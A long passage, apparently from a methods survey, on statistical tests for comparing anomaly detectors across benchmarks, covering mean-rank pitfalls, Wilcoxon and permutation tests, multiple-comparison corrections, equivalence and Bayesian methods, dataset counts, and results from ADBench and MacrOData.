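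With ten datasets, the lead of one rank is not significant either way. But with 40 datasets in the same proportions, the critical difference falls to 0.96. B would then be significantly better than A under the Nemenyi test, even though A beat B on 24 of the 40.

*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) argues for this reason that researchers should stop using the test. In one of its examples, two classifiers each win ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so any direct comparison gives p = 1, which is no evidence at all of a difference. Adding three other classifiers makes the test find a significant difference between the original two.

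They credit a reviewer with pointing out how easily this could happen in practice. Researchers often test a new method together with several weaker versions of it. On datasets where the new method beats an old rival, the weaker versions often beat the rival too, which lowers its rank further. Where the rival wins, the weaker versions finish below the new method and don't affect its rank. In the example above, C, D and E could be weaker versions of B.

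Adding detectors to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two classifiers whose average results were 1.5 standard deviations apart, and tested them on 20 datasets. A sign test, which only counts how many datasets each one wins, detected the difference 94% of the time. After they added three much better classifiers, the mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time. The added classifiers always took the top three places, so the gap in mean rank between the original two stayed the same. But the factor k(k + 1)/6 in the formula rose from 1 to 5, which made the critical difference √5 times as large.

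They found the same problem in real results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared naive Bayes, a simple probability model, with an extension called hidden naive Bayes, each time including two of the other five classifiers. The mean-rank test found a significant difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes with seven of the ten possible pairs of added classifiers, but not with the other three. A direct test of the two, which doesn't depend on the other classifiers, gave p = 0.0002.

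Mean rank is a reasonable way to describe how a fixed set of detectors compare as a group, if a user would choose from that set. It doesn't help show that detector B is better than detector A, because the evidence for that is in the scores of A and B alone. Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair using only that pair's scores.

### A Wilcoxon signed-rank test by hand

The usual test for comparing two detectors is the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*. The table shows it applied to Isolation Forest and kNN on the first ten datasets, alphabetically, from Bershtman and Cohen's contaminated test. The last column ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs.

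| Dataset | Isolation Forest | kNN | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 53.9 | 59.0 | −5.1 | 6 |
| annthyroid | 82.9 | 72.3 | +10.6 | 8 |
| backdoor | 72.9 | 76.6 | −3.7 | 4 |
| breastw | 98.9 | 98.4 | +0.5 | 1 |
| campaign | 71.2 | 69.1 | +2.1 | 3 |
| cardio | 93.1 | 80.8 | +12.3 | 9 |
| Cardiotocography | 68.8 | 55.0 | +13.8 | 10 |
| celeba | 69.6 | 62.4 | +7.2 | 7 |
| census | 59.9 | 64.1 | −4.2 | 5 |
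| cover | 89.6 | 90.2 | −0.6 | 2 |

The ranks of Isolation Forest's wins add up to 8 + 1 + 3 + 9 + 10 + 7 = 38, and the ranks of its losses add up to 6 + 4 + 5 + 2 = 17. If the two detectors were equally good, each rank would be as likely to belong to a win as to a loss. Of the 1,024 ways to assign wins and losses to the ten ranks, 330 give a split at least as uneven as 38 to 17, so p = 0.32. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the smaller sum were 8 or less.

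The Wilcoxon test takes the size of the differences into account, but it uses their ranks, so a single large difference has limited influence. Adding the http dataset, where Isolation Forest leads by 98.4 points, raises the mean difference from 3.3 to 11.9 points. In the Wilcoxon test, http gets rank 11, and p falls to 0.17.

Duplicate datasets affect the result more. Isolation Forest's two largest wins are on cardio and Cardiotocography, which are near-duplicates. Removing cardio raises the p-value from 0.32 to 0.57.

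The Wilcoxon test also assumes that, if neither detector is better, the differences are spread symmetrically around zero. When this is doubtful, Benavoli and colleagues suggest the sign test, which doesn't need this assumption but misses more real differences. On the ten datasets here, one detector wins six times and the other four, so the sign test gives p = 0.75.

### Correcting for 91 pairs

Fourteen detectors make 14 × 13/2 = 91 pairs. If none of them really differed and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, about 4.6 pairs would come out significant on average. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a pair would need a p-value below 0.00055.

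The *Holm correction* also keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it misses fewer real differences. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it is at or below that threshold, the researcher compares the next p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests that remain. The researcher continues until a p-value is above its threshold, and then neither that pair nor any after it counts as significant.

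The p-values in the next table come from *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares five time series classifiers on 108 datasets, using the Wilcoxon test on each of the ten pairs.

| Step | Pair | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | ResNet and each of the others | 0.0001 or less | 0.0050 to 0.0071 | yes |
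| 5 | MultiROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | yes |
| 6 | MultiROCKET and ROCKET | 0.0023 | 0.0100 | yes |
| 7 | MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.0149 | 0.0125 | no, stop |
| 8 | H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime | 0.0489 | – | no |
| 9 | ROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.1549 | – | no |
| 10 | ROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.7452 | – | no |

The p-value for MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime does not depend on the other classifiers, but the threshold does. If the researchers had left out InceptionTime, there would have been six pairs, with only two remaining when they reached MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime. The threshold would then have been 0.025, and the difference would have been significant. Replacing the Nemenyi test with Wilcoxon tests and a Holm correction therefore removes only part of the dependence on other detectors.

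Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues demonstrated this on a larger scale. They compared four classifiers alongside every possible set of four more from a pool of 19, which gave 3,876 combinations. Depending on which classifiers were added, they found four different patterns of significant differences among the original four. They also point out that someone can get the result that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best existing one by adding enough other methods to the comparison.

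They would drop the correction, partly because a full correction would have to count every version of a method that its inventor tried and discarded, which nobody can do. That is a fair reason not to take corrected p-values literally, but dropping the correction makes the problem worse. A reader who looks for significant differences among 91 uncorrected pairs will find several even if all the detectors are equally good.

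A better solution is to test only the comparisons that matter, provided the researcher chooses them before seeing the results. Bershtman and Cohen wanted to know whether FOCUS beats existing detectors, so they compared it with 16 baselines and corrected for 16 tests. On contaminated data, all 16 differences were significant, with corrected p-values of at most 0.034. If they had corrected for all 136 pairs among the 17 methods, FOCUS's lead over kNN, which had an uncorrected p-value of about 0.02, would almost certainly not have been significant. Their choice suits a paper about one new method but not a survey that looks for the best detector, because the winner is known only after all the detectors have been compared.

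### Permutation tests

Ding and colleagues use a *permutation test* for each pair of detectors. They add up the differences in performance over all datasets, then randomly flip the signs of the differences many times and count how often the new total is at least as large as the original. For the ten datasets in the Wilcoxon example, the differences add up to 32.9 points in Isolation Forest's favour. Of the 1,024 ways to choose the signs, 94 give a total at least that large, so p = 0.09, or 0.18 for a two-sided test.

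They prefer this test to the Wilcoxon test because it uses the actual size of each difference. Under this test, OutFormer is significantly better than EGMM over all of MacrOData, though their mean ranks differ by only 0.04.

However, a few large differences can outweigh many small ones. Suppose one detector wins by 20 points on eight datasets and loses by one point on 40. It is significantly better under the permutation test (two-sided p = 0.04) but significantly worse under the Wilcoxon test (p = 0.01). Both results are valid, because the first detector has the higher mean score but the other would usually do slightly better on a new dataset of the same kind. A user who wants to avoid large failures should prefer the first.

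Using the size of differences also requires that a one-point difference mean about the same on every dataset. This is questionable for AP, since a five-point gap is small when scores are near 0.9 but very large when they are near 0.05.

Ding and colleagues compute a one-sided p-value and treat two detectors as different if it is at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. This gives two equally good detectors a 10% chance of appearing different, rather than 5%. If no detectors differed, about nine of the 91 pairs would be false positives without a correction.

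### Showing every pair

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose replacing the critical difference diagram with a grid that has a cell for each pair of methods. Each cell gives the mean difference in score, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. For example, the cell for MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime shows a mean lead of 1.3 points in accuracy, 60 wins, 12 ties, 36 losses and p = 0.0149. The methods are ordered by mean score, so adding another method changes neither the existing cells nor the relative order of the existing methods.

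The grid makes it much harder to hide large losses behind many small wins. Its weakness is that it orders detectors by mean score, which gives a dataset like http a lot of influence. It also becomes hard to read with many detectors, and its uncorrected p-values make it easy to pick out differences that are significant only by chance.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues answer the last point by using p-values to describe how strongly two columns of results differ, not to predict results on new datasets. They argue that benchmark datasets are not a random sample of anything, and that researchers have often developed their methods on them. This argument applies to every test in this section. A small p-value can show that a lead is unlikely to be luck if the datasets are independent and typical of those a user will meet, but the test cannot check either condition.

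### Magnitude-aware ranks

Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (*MARS*, 2026) try to keep a single ranking while accounting for the size of the gaps between scores. On each dataset, they multiply a method's rank by a weight, which is the distance from the worst score to the best divided by the distance from the worst score to the method's own. The best method has a weight of 1, and the weight grows as a method's score approaches the worst. For the worst method, the formula would divide by zero, so they assign it a weight somewhat above the largest of the others.

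In one of their artificial examples, methods A, B and C score 0.95, 0.50 and 0.30 on 20 datasets, and 0.94, 0.95 and 0.30 on 20 others. A and B have the same mean rank, 1.5, although B does much worse than A on half the datasets. On the first 20 datasets, B's weight is 0.65/0.20 = 3.25, so its rank of 2 becomes 6.5. Over all 40, A averages 1.5 and B 3.75, so the new ranking puts A clearly ahead.

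These weights make the dependence on other detectors worse. If C had scored 0.49 instead of 0.30 on the first 20 datasets, B's weight there would have been 0.46/0.01 = 46, and its average would have risen from 3.75 to 46.5 with no change in B's own results.

The adjusted critical difference can also miss obvious differences. In another example from Rajabinasab and colleagues, eight methods are compared on 40 simulated datasets. One has an underlying accuracy of 0.92 and another 0.85, and each result includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The better method should win on about 99% of datasets, but MARS does not separate the two. Rajabinasab and colleagues defend this by saying that the two could occasionally swap places, but an occasional swap on one dataset is no reason to doubt which method is better over 40.

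MARS was tested only on six artificial scenarios, most of them designed to show ordinary ranks failing. Until someone tests it on real results, the number of wins and the mean difference for each pair of detectors are a safer way to show the size of the gaps.

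## Deciding how many datasets are enough and what a null result means

When two detectors don't differ significantly, you can't tell from the p-value whether they are equally good or the comparison had too few datasets, because the p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the number of datasets.

### How often a real difference goes undetected

Suppose detector A beats detector B on 60% of all datasets of a certain kind. A researcher tests both on 57 of these datasets, the number in ADBench, and applies a two-sided sign test at the 5% level.

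If the detectors were equally good, A would win 28.5 of the 57 comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of √57/2 = 3.77. A result in A's favour is significant if A wins at least 1.96 standard deviations more than that, or 35.9 times. But if A's true win rate is 60%, it wins 34.2 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(57 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 3.70. The threshold is 0.46 standard deviations above that average, so A has a 32% chance of reaching it.

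This calculation approximates the number of wins with a bell curve. Because wins are whole numbers, the exact test requires 37 of them, which lowers the researcher's chance of detecting A's advantage to about 27%.

The same approximation gives the number of datasets needed for an 80% chance of a significant result:

N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The exact test needs about 200 datasets. The table shows both calculations for other win rates.

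| True win rate | Chance of a significant result with 57 datasets | Datasets needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 11% | 783 |
| 60% | 32% | 194 |
| 65% | 63% | 85 |
| 70% | 88% | 47 |
| 80% | over 99% | 20 |

ADBench is therefore large enough to reveal a detector that wins on 70% of datasets, but not one that wins on 60%. Small comparisons also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. If A's true win rate is 60%, it needs 37 wins on 57 datasets (65%) for a significant result, so every significant result in its favour overstates that rate.

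The Wilcoxon test usually misses fewer real differences than the sign test. If the differences between the detectors follow a normal distribution, it needs about 130 datasets, compared with 194 for the sign test. Correcting for many comparisons raises the number of datasets needed. With a Bonferroni correction for the 91 pairs among 14 detectors, the sign test needs about 460.

A confidence interval shows which win rates are still plausible after a null result. If A wins on 31 of the 57 datasets, the sign test gives p ≈ 0.6, and a 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 42% to 67%, so A might be slightly worse than B or might win on two datasets out of three.

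### Testing for equivalence

To show that two detectors, A and B, are about equally good, the researcher first has to choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter to a user. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the difference is at least as large as this margin. To reject it, the researcher needs one test to show that A is not better than B by the margin or more, and another to show that A is not worse by that much. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can call the detectors equivalent. For a mean difference, this amounts to checking whether its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

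In the ten-dataset Wilcoxon example, Isolation Forest led kNN by 3.3 points of ROC AUC on average. The differences had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, which gives a 90% interval from −0.9 to 7.4 points. With an equivalence margin of one point, these results establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

Showing equivalence usually takes more datasets than people expect. If two detectors had the same average performance and their differences varied as much as in this example, the researcher would need about 440 datasets for an 80% chance of showing that they are within one point of each other. Showing that they are within two points would take about 110.

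Two detectors with equal averages can also perform very differently on individual datasets. In the example, only two of the ten differences were smaller than one point, and the largest was nearly 14. A user with a single dataset could gain or lose a lot by choosing one detector over the other, even if a larger study found them equally good on average. The researcher should therefore also report how often the difference on individual datasets exceeds the margin.

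The margin should come from the intended use. A bank with 100 frauds a month can decide whether it would change software to catch two more of them. ROC AUC is harder to translate into practical terms because the importance of a 0.01 gain depends on the starting value. An increase from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the number of wrongly ordered pairs, while an increase from 0.60 to 0.61 removes only one in forty.

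### Bayesian comparison

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) argues that researchers should stop using significance tests to compare classifiers. Its co-authors include Demšar, whose 2006 procedure most mean-rank comparisons follow. The paper proposes estimating the probabilities that the first classifier is practically better, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent. It counts a difference in accuracy of less than one percentage point as equivalence and calls this range the *region of practical equivalence*, though other fields may need a different range.

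One of their methods, a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test, starts with the mean difference between two classifiers on each dataset and adds an artificial difference of zero, with little weight, to represent the prior assumption. It then gives the datasets random weights and averages the differences for every pair of datasets, including each dataset paired with itself. It separately adds up the weights of the averages below −1 point, between −1 and 1, and above 1. After 150,000 repetitions with new weights, the probability of equivalence is the share of repetitions in which the middle range had the most weight.

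A probability of 0.95 therefore means that a difference of less than a point is very probably more common than a larger difference in either direction. It does not mean that the classifiers differ by less than a point on 95% of datasets.

The table gives results for some of the ten pairs of classifiers compared on 54 datasets. AODE and hidden naive Bayes both extend naive Bayes, J48 is a decision tree, and J48 grafted is a variant of J48.

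| First and second classifier | Wilcoxon p-value | First practically better | Equivalent | Second practically better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| Naive Bayes, J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |
| J48, J48 grafted | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Naive Bayes, AODE | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |

Neither of the first two pairs differs significantly, but only the first pair is probably equivalent. Naive Bayes and J48 often differ by more than a point, in either direction. The third pair differs significantly, but the difference is too small to matter.

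Benavoli and colleagues also tested the ten pairs of classifiers on each dataset separately, for a total of 540 comparisons. An ordinary test showed no significant difference in 341 of them. Their Bayesian test showed the classifiers to be equivalent in 74 of these (22%) and was inconclusive in the rest, so most of the null results were uninformative. Of the 199 significant differences, the Bayesian test confirmed 142 as large enough to matter and showed equivalence in six.

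They drew these conclusions only when the probability was above 0.95, a threshold they derived by assuming that a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as reaching none. Someone who considers it only five times as bad would use 0.80.

The choice of prior had little effect. Moving the artificial difference from zero to either extreme changed the 0.956 for AODE and hidden naive Bayes only to 0.950 or 0.961. The choice of model can matter much more. Benavoli and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model, which accounts for how much results vary between repeated runs on the same dataset. For AODE and J48, the probability of equivalence was 0.03 under the Bayesian Wilcoxon test but 0.51 under the hierarchical model. Benavoli and colleagues prefer the hierarchical model because it uses more of the data. Reporting only one of these probabilities would hide how uncertain the conclusion is.

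### Trivial differences in large comparisons

With enough datasets, almost any difference becomes significant. To pass the sign test on 57 datasets, a detector has to win on 65% of them. The threshold falls to 52% on MacrOData's 2,446 datasets and to 50.6% on the 25,685 that Emmott and colleagues built. If the differences between two detectors have a standard deviation of 7.2 points, as in the Isolation Forest and kNN example, a mean lead of 0.3 points is significant on 2,446 datasets.

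More repetitions on the same data can also make a negligible difference statistically significant. On the hepatitis dataset, AODE's accuracy was 0.2 points higher than that of naive Bayes. Benavoli and colleagues got a p-value of 0.077 from 15 of their 100 cross-validation results and 0.048 from all 100, although their Bayesian test gave a probability of practically 1 that the classifiers were equivalent.

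Researchers can avoid both errors by reporting the mean difference with a confidence interval and comparing the interval with a margin they chose in advance. The table shows how to read a 95% interval when the margin is one point. For equivalence, using a 95% interval is slightly stricter than the test described above, which uses a 90% interval.

| 95% interval for A's mean lead, in points | Conclusion |
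|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.6 | equivalent on average |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | A is better, but not by enough to matter |
| 0.2 to 3.0 | A is better, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 1.4 to 3.0 | A is better by enough to matter |
| −1.8 to 8.4 | undecided |

The last row is the result for Isolation Forest and kNN on the ten datasets. A significance test would group the first and last rows as "not significant" and the other three as "significant".

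### Why related datasets count for less

All these calculations assume the datasets are independent. If several come from the same source, a detector that does well on one will probably do well on the others, so each further dataset from that source adds less information.

Suppose there are N datasets in groups of m, and that ρ is the correlation between the results of two datasets in the same group. The result here is the difference between two detectors, not the score of either. If each difference has variance σ², the sum of a group's m differences has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The second term comes from the m(m − 1) correlated pairs. It makes the variance of the overall mean 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent datasets, so the effective number of datasets is

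N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The 25,685 datasets come from 19 sources, an average of about 1,352 per source. If the correlation within a source is 0.1, the effective number of datasets is 25,685/(1 + 1,351 × 0.1), or about 189, slightly fewer than the 194 independent datasets needed to detect a 60% win rate. The table also applies the formula to SynBench, whose 800 datasets come from five generators.

| Collection | Datasets | Sources | Effective number if ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 |
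|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmott and colleagues | 25,685 | 19 | 1,770 | 189 | 38 |
| SynBench | 800 | 5 | 309 | 47 | 10 |

However many datasets a researcher draws from a fixed set of sources, the effective number can't exceed the number of sources divided by the correlation ρ. For 19 sources and a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 190, and the researcher would need new sources to exceed it. Drawing 20 datasets from each source, or 380 in total, already gives an effective number of 131.

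The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the true value may differ between pairs of detectors. The published results suggest that it isn't negligible. When Emmott and colleagues let each detector's effect vary by source, among other changes, their regression explained 73% of the variation, up from 50%. Some of this increase comes from the other changes, so it doesn't give a value for ρ.

A researcher can avoid guessing ρ by averaging the differences within each source and testing the 19 averages. This is necessary only if the conclusion is meant to cover other sources. Someone who will use the detectors only on data from these 19 sources can count datasets within a source as separate evidence.

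The formula assumes that groups are equally large and that datasets from different groups are unrelated. The second assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Ding and colleagues removed duplicate tables from OddBench, but they describe no limit on how many different tables could come from one project or organisation.

### How often the winner changes

Klüttermann and colleagues measured how much a ranking of detectors depends on how the comparison is designed. They used the 690 OddBench datasets with public labels and took at most 5,000 training and 5,000 test items from each. The seven detectors were kNN, LOF, Isolation Forest, HBOS (a histogram for each column), principal component analysis, CBLOF (distances to large clusters), and SEAN (an ensemble of simple detectors).

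They varied four choices:

- which datasets to include, normally a random 100 of the 690
- whether to use ROC AUC or the area under the precision-recall curve
- the hyperparameters of each detector
- the random seeds

For each choice, they simulated 100 random variants while keeping the other three fixed. They then calculated the *rank instability*:

σ_rank = mean over detectors of [standard deviation over settings of Rank(detector, setting)].

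A setting is one complete set of choices, and a detector's rank in a setting is its mean rank over the datasets in that setting. Suppose one detector has mean ranks of 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6 in three settings, and another has 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8. The standard deviations of the two detectors' ranks are 0.2 and 0.4, so the rank instability is 0.3.

Five of the seven detectors each came first in more than 10% of the 1,016 settings. HBOS came first in only one, and CBLOF in none. A researcher could make any of the five look best by choosing a suitable setting, but could hardly do the same for HBOS or CBLOF.

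Klüttermann and colleagues write that at most eight random settings are enough to find one in which a competitive detector wins. This can be true only on average, because a detector that wins in one setting out of eight has about a 66% chance of winning at least once in eight random settings.

The reported rank instability is about 0.34. Over all settings, mean ranks ranged from 3.37 for kNN to 4.88 for CBLOF, a spread of 1.51, so detectors next to each other in the ranking were about 0.25 apart on average. By a rough calculation, an instability of 0.34 would make two such neighbours swap places in about 31% of settings, but the best and worst detectors would almost never swap.

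The choice of datasets and the hyperparameters had the largest effects. The performance measure mattered less, and the random seeds hardly mattered. Klüttermann and colleagues think hyperparameters would matter even more for neural detectors, which have more of them. That is plausible, but the size of the effect also depends on how the researchers draw the hyperparameter values. Random draws can include values that no experienced user would choose, which would make rankings look less stable than they are in careful comparisons.

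### Are 200 datasets enough?

Klüttermann and colleagues found that instability fell to about 0.2 with 200 datasets and that adding more helped less and less, because the other choices still varied. They recommend using at least 200 datasets when computationally feasible. Few collections are that large. One is MacrOData, which Klüttermann helped build.

The study gives no reason for choosing 0.2 as the acceptable level, beyond calling it comparatively reliable. At that level, two neighbouring detectors 0.25 apart would still swap places in about 20% of settings. Far fewer datasets would be enough if the only question were whether kNN is better than CBLOF. The number needed depends on how far apart the detectors are, and another seven detectors could be much closer together or much further apart. The study also included only detectors that run quickly.

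It is also unclear how much using 200 datasets helps. With seven detectors, the standard deviation of a detector's rank across datasets is at most 2 on average. Choosing 100 datasets at random can therefore contribute at most 2/√100 = 0.2 to the instability, while choosing 25 can contribute up to 0.4. If the 0.34 comes from settings with 100 datasets, most of it must come from choices other than the datasets, and using 200 datasets could not reduce it to 0.2. The 0.34 more likely describes comparisons with fewer datasets, and Klüttermann and colleagues tested some with only 25.

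Using a single collection makes large comparisons look more stable than they are, because larger selections overlap more. Two random selections of 200 datasets from the same 690 share about 58, and two selections of 400 share about 232. Selections of all 690 are identical, so the variation disappears, but this doesn't show how the ranking would change on datasets from elsewhere. If OddBench were a random sample of the datasets users might meet, the variation from choosing 200 new datasets would be about 19% larger than from choosing 200 within the collection. If OddBench is unusual in some way, the difference could be greater.

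The recommendation is close to the 194 datasets needed to detect a 60% win rate, but only by coincidence, because the two numbers are answers to different questions. Two hundred independent datasets are a reasonable target for a general survey of detectors that perform similarly, but a smaller comparison that finds a large and consistent difference shouldn't be dismissed. A hospital that can find only 20 relevant datasets can still detect a difference if one detector wins on 80% of them, and it would learn little from adding 180 datasets about payments and factories. It is easier to accept Klüttermann and colleagues' advice that, when computing time is limited, researchers should add varied datasets before adding random seeds or similar performance measures.

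### How to report changes in a ranking

The following procedure shows readers how far a ranking depends on the researcher's choices. Much of it reuses results that the researcher already has.

1. **Set the margin and the number of datasets.** Before running the test, state the smallest difference that would matter and calculate how many datasets are needed to detect it. Use the effective number if some datasets share a source. If too few are available, say in advance which differences the comparison can't detect.
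2. **List the reasonable alternatives.** Include only choices that someone could defend without seeing the results, such as another standard measure, a different range of hyperparameters, or leaving out embeddings. Choose one combination as the main analysis.
3. **Save the score of every item.** The researcher can then change the measure or the selection of datasets without running the detectors again.
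4. **Run several hyperparameter settings per detector.** Klüttermann and colleagues sampled ten values for each detector and combined them at random. Ten runs for each of seven detectors are 70 runs per dataset, but they allow ten million combinations.
5. **Resample the sources.** Draw as many sources as the collection has, with replacement, and include all datasets from each one drawn. Recalculate the ranking and repeat this 1,000 times. Resampling individual datasets would make the ranking look too stable if several come from one source.
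6. **Change one choice at a time, then several together.** The first shows which choice matters, and the second shows how far the ranking can move. Report clean and contaminated training separately.
7. **Publish the changes for each detector and each important pair.** For each detector, give its mean rank in the main analysis, its lowest and highest mean rank, and how often it came first. For each pair, give the mean difference with its interval, and name any choice that reverses the order or removes most of the lead, as leaving out http did for Isolation Forest and kNN under contaminated training.
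8. **Don't treat settings as independent evidence.** A detector that comes first in 80% of settings does not have an 80% probability of being the best. The settings reuse the same datasets, and the percentage depends on which alternatives the researcher listed.
9. **Match the conclusion to the results.** If the leader changes under reasonable alternatives, name the group of detectors that lead in some of them. Call them equivalent only if the intervals for their differences lie within the margin.

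## What the large benchmarks have found

Emmott and colleagues recommend Isolation Forest for general use. Han and colleagues found no clear winner among 14 unsupervised detectors, and Ding and colleagues ranked a pretrained network first. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the three studies trained their detectors differently and tested them on different kinds of anomaly.

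### Isolation Forest and irrelevant columns

Emmott and colleagues averaged the log odds of each detector's ROC AUC over the datasets on which at least one detector beat chance. The table shows these averages converted back to ROC AUC. ABOD (angle-based outlier detection) measures how much the directions from an item to its neighbours vary. These directions vary little for an item at the edge of the data.

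| Detector | All datasets | No irrelevant columns added | Most irrelevant columns added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.748 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian-mixture ensemble (EGMM) | 0.725 | 0.794 | 0.612 |
| LOF | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.650 |
| Kernel density estimator | 0.722 | 0.806 | 0.634 |
| ABOD | 0.721 | 0.797 | 0.609 |
| One-class SVM | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.640 |

Isolation Forest leads overall but ranks only fourth on datasets without added columns. Adding irrelevant columns lowers its score by about 10 points and lowers the scores of EGMM, the density estimator and ABOD by 17 to 19. This is probably because distances and densities combine all columns, so noise in some of them hides a deviation in the others, while a tree that splits on a noise column only wastes a step. Isolation Forest's inventors had warned that it might fail when only a few of many columns matter, but in these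 tests irrelevant columns lowered its rivals' scores more.

The overall ranking therefore depends on how much noise the researchers added, and three of their four noise levels included some. They acknowledge that their comparison would have looked very different without the irrelevant columns. They recommend Isolation Forest when there are many columns of unknown quality, and ABOD or a density method when the user trusts the columns. Even Isolation Forest was not significantly better than chance on 55% of their datasets, at the 0.001 level.

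### No clear winner in ADBench

Han and colleagues ran 98,436 experiments, including tests with labels and with corrupted data. For the main comparison, they trained 14 unsupervised detectors with default settings on contaminated data and compared them on 57 datasets using Wilcoxon tests with a Holm correction. No detector was significantly better than all the others. CBLOF, which scores items by their distance to large clusters, did best on average. Two neural networks, DeepSVDD and DAGMM, did worse than older methods.

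This result doesn't show that the detectors are equally good, because with 57 datasets and a correction for 91 pairwise comparisons, the tests would usually miss the difference between two detectors when one beats the other on 60% of datasets. Han and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out an algorithm that is best for every task. But the theorem covers all conceivable problems, and real tables are a small, unusual subset of those, so one detector could still be better on most real tables.

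Some detectors did stand out in the tests on synthetic anomalies. LOF did best on local anomalies and kNN on global ones, both by statistically significant margins. LOF also ranked second on dependency anomalies. The one-class SVM did best on clustered anomalies, where LOF did poorly. Real datasets often mix several types, which may be one reason no detector stood out on them.

Han and colleagues' result for clustered anomalies seems to contradict that of Emmott and colleagues, but the two studies mean different things by "clustered". Han and colleagues shifted the anomalies far from the normal items, whereas Emmott and colleagues measured only how tightly the anomalies were packed, so their clusters could lie among the normal items. Emmott and colleagues recommend ABOD or LOF for clustered anomalies. On their datasets with tightly packed anomalies, ABOD's average corresponds to a ROC AUC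 of 0.74 and LOF's to 0.68, while the one-class SVM was close to chance at 0.51.

LOF's settings probably matter too. With the usual default of 20 neighbours, LOF can't detect a cluster of 50 anomalies, because each one has 20 others close by. Emmott and colleagues used 3% of the dataset, or 180 neighbours among 6,000 items, which is well above the size of such a cluster. A user who expects repeated attacks or faults should therefore set the number of neighbours above the size of the largest likely group of similar anomalies.

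### The value of a few labels

Han and colleagues also tested seven semi-supervised detectors, which combine some labelled anomalies with unlabelled data, and nine supervised classifiers. They varied the share of training anomalies that had labels.

| Training anomalies with labels | Median ROC AUC, semi-supervised | Median ROC AUC, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.756 | 0.608 |
| 5% | 0.810 | 0.727 |

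With 1% of the anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised detectors outperformed CBLOF, the best unsupervised detector, while most supervised classifiers needed 10% to do so. A dataset with ADBench's median size of 5,393 items and median anomaly share of 5% has about 189 anomalies in the training data, so 1% is only about two of them and 10% is only about 19.

Labels will probably help less in practice than they did in these tests, where the labelled anomalies were a random sample and so resembled the anomalies in the test data. A bank's labelled frauds are the ones it has already caught, and they may be little help in detecting the ones it misses. ADBench's code also put copies of some items in both the training and test data, which helps detectors that use labels.

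Labels help less when every anomaly deviates in its own way. On the synthetic local anomalies, all but one of the label-based detectors did worse than LOF even with every training anomaly labelled. The exception, XGBOD, beat LOF only when more than half of them were labelled. But users can take advantage of LOF's strength here only if they know in advance that the anomalies are local.

The label-based detectors were also less sensitive to repeated anomalies. When Han and colleagues included each anomaly six times in both the training and test data, the median ROC AUC fell by 16% for unsupervised detectors but hardly changed for semi-supervised and supervised ones. Labelling mistakes did little harm as long as they were rare. Flipping 5% of the labels lowered the median ROC AUC by 1.5% for semi-supervised detectors and 1.9% for supervised ones.

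### MacrOData's results on real and synthetic data

Ding and colleagues trained 14 detectors on clean data for MacrOData and found many significant differences between them. OutFormer has the best mean rank in their combined results, followed by EGMM and TabPFN-OD. The published averages match the 2,246 public datasets rather than all 2,446, and 800 of those public datasets are synthetic. The table therefore shows the mean ranks for each collection, first by AP and then by ROC AUC. DTE-NP ranks items by their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours, and DTE-C is a neural network from the same paper.

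| Detector | OddBench (AP / ROC AUC) | OvRBench (AP / ROC AUC) | SynBench (AP / ROC AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 5.43 / 5.62 | 5.88 / 6.15 | 3.34 / 3.30 |
| EGMM | 5.83 / 5.73 | 5.57 / 5.66 | 3.40 / 3.09 |
| DTE-NP | 5.91 / 5.44 | 5.94 / 5.85 | 6.47 / 5.84 |
| TabPFN-OD | 6.12 / 6.07 | 6.22 / 6.39 | 3.51 / 3.36 |
| One-class SVM | 6.42 / 7.44 | 6.97 / 7.71 | 10.77 / 11.30 |
| kNN | 6.76 / 6.10 | 6.51 / 6.01 | 6.77 / 6.52 |
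| LOF | 6.86 / 7.14 | 6.97 / 7.04 | 4.92 / 5.18 |
| DTE-C | 7.64 / 7.11 | 7.26 / 6.76 | 5.58 / 5.01 |
| Isolation Forest | 8.43 / 7.43 | 7.99 / 7.30 | 12.02 / 11.42 |
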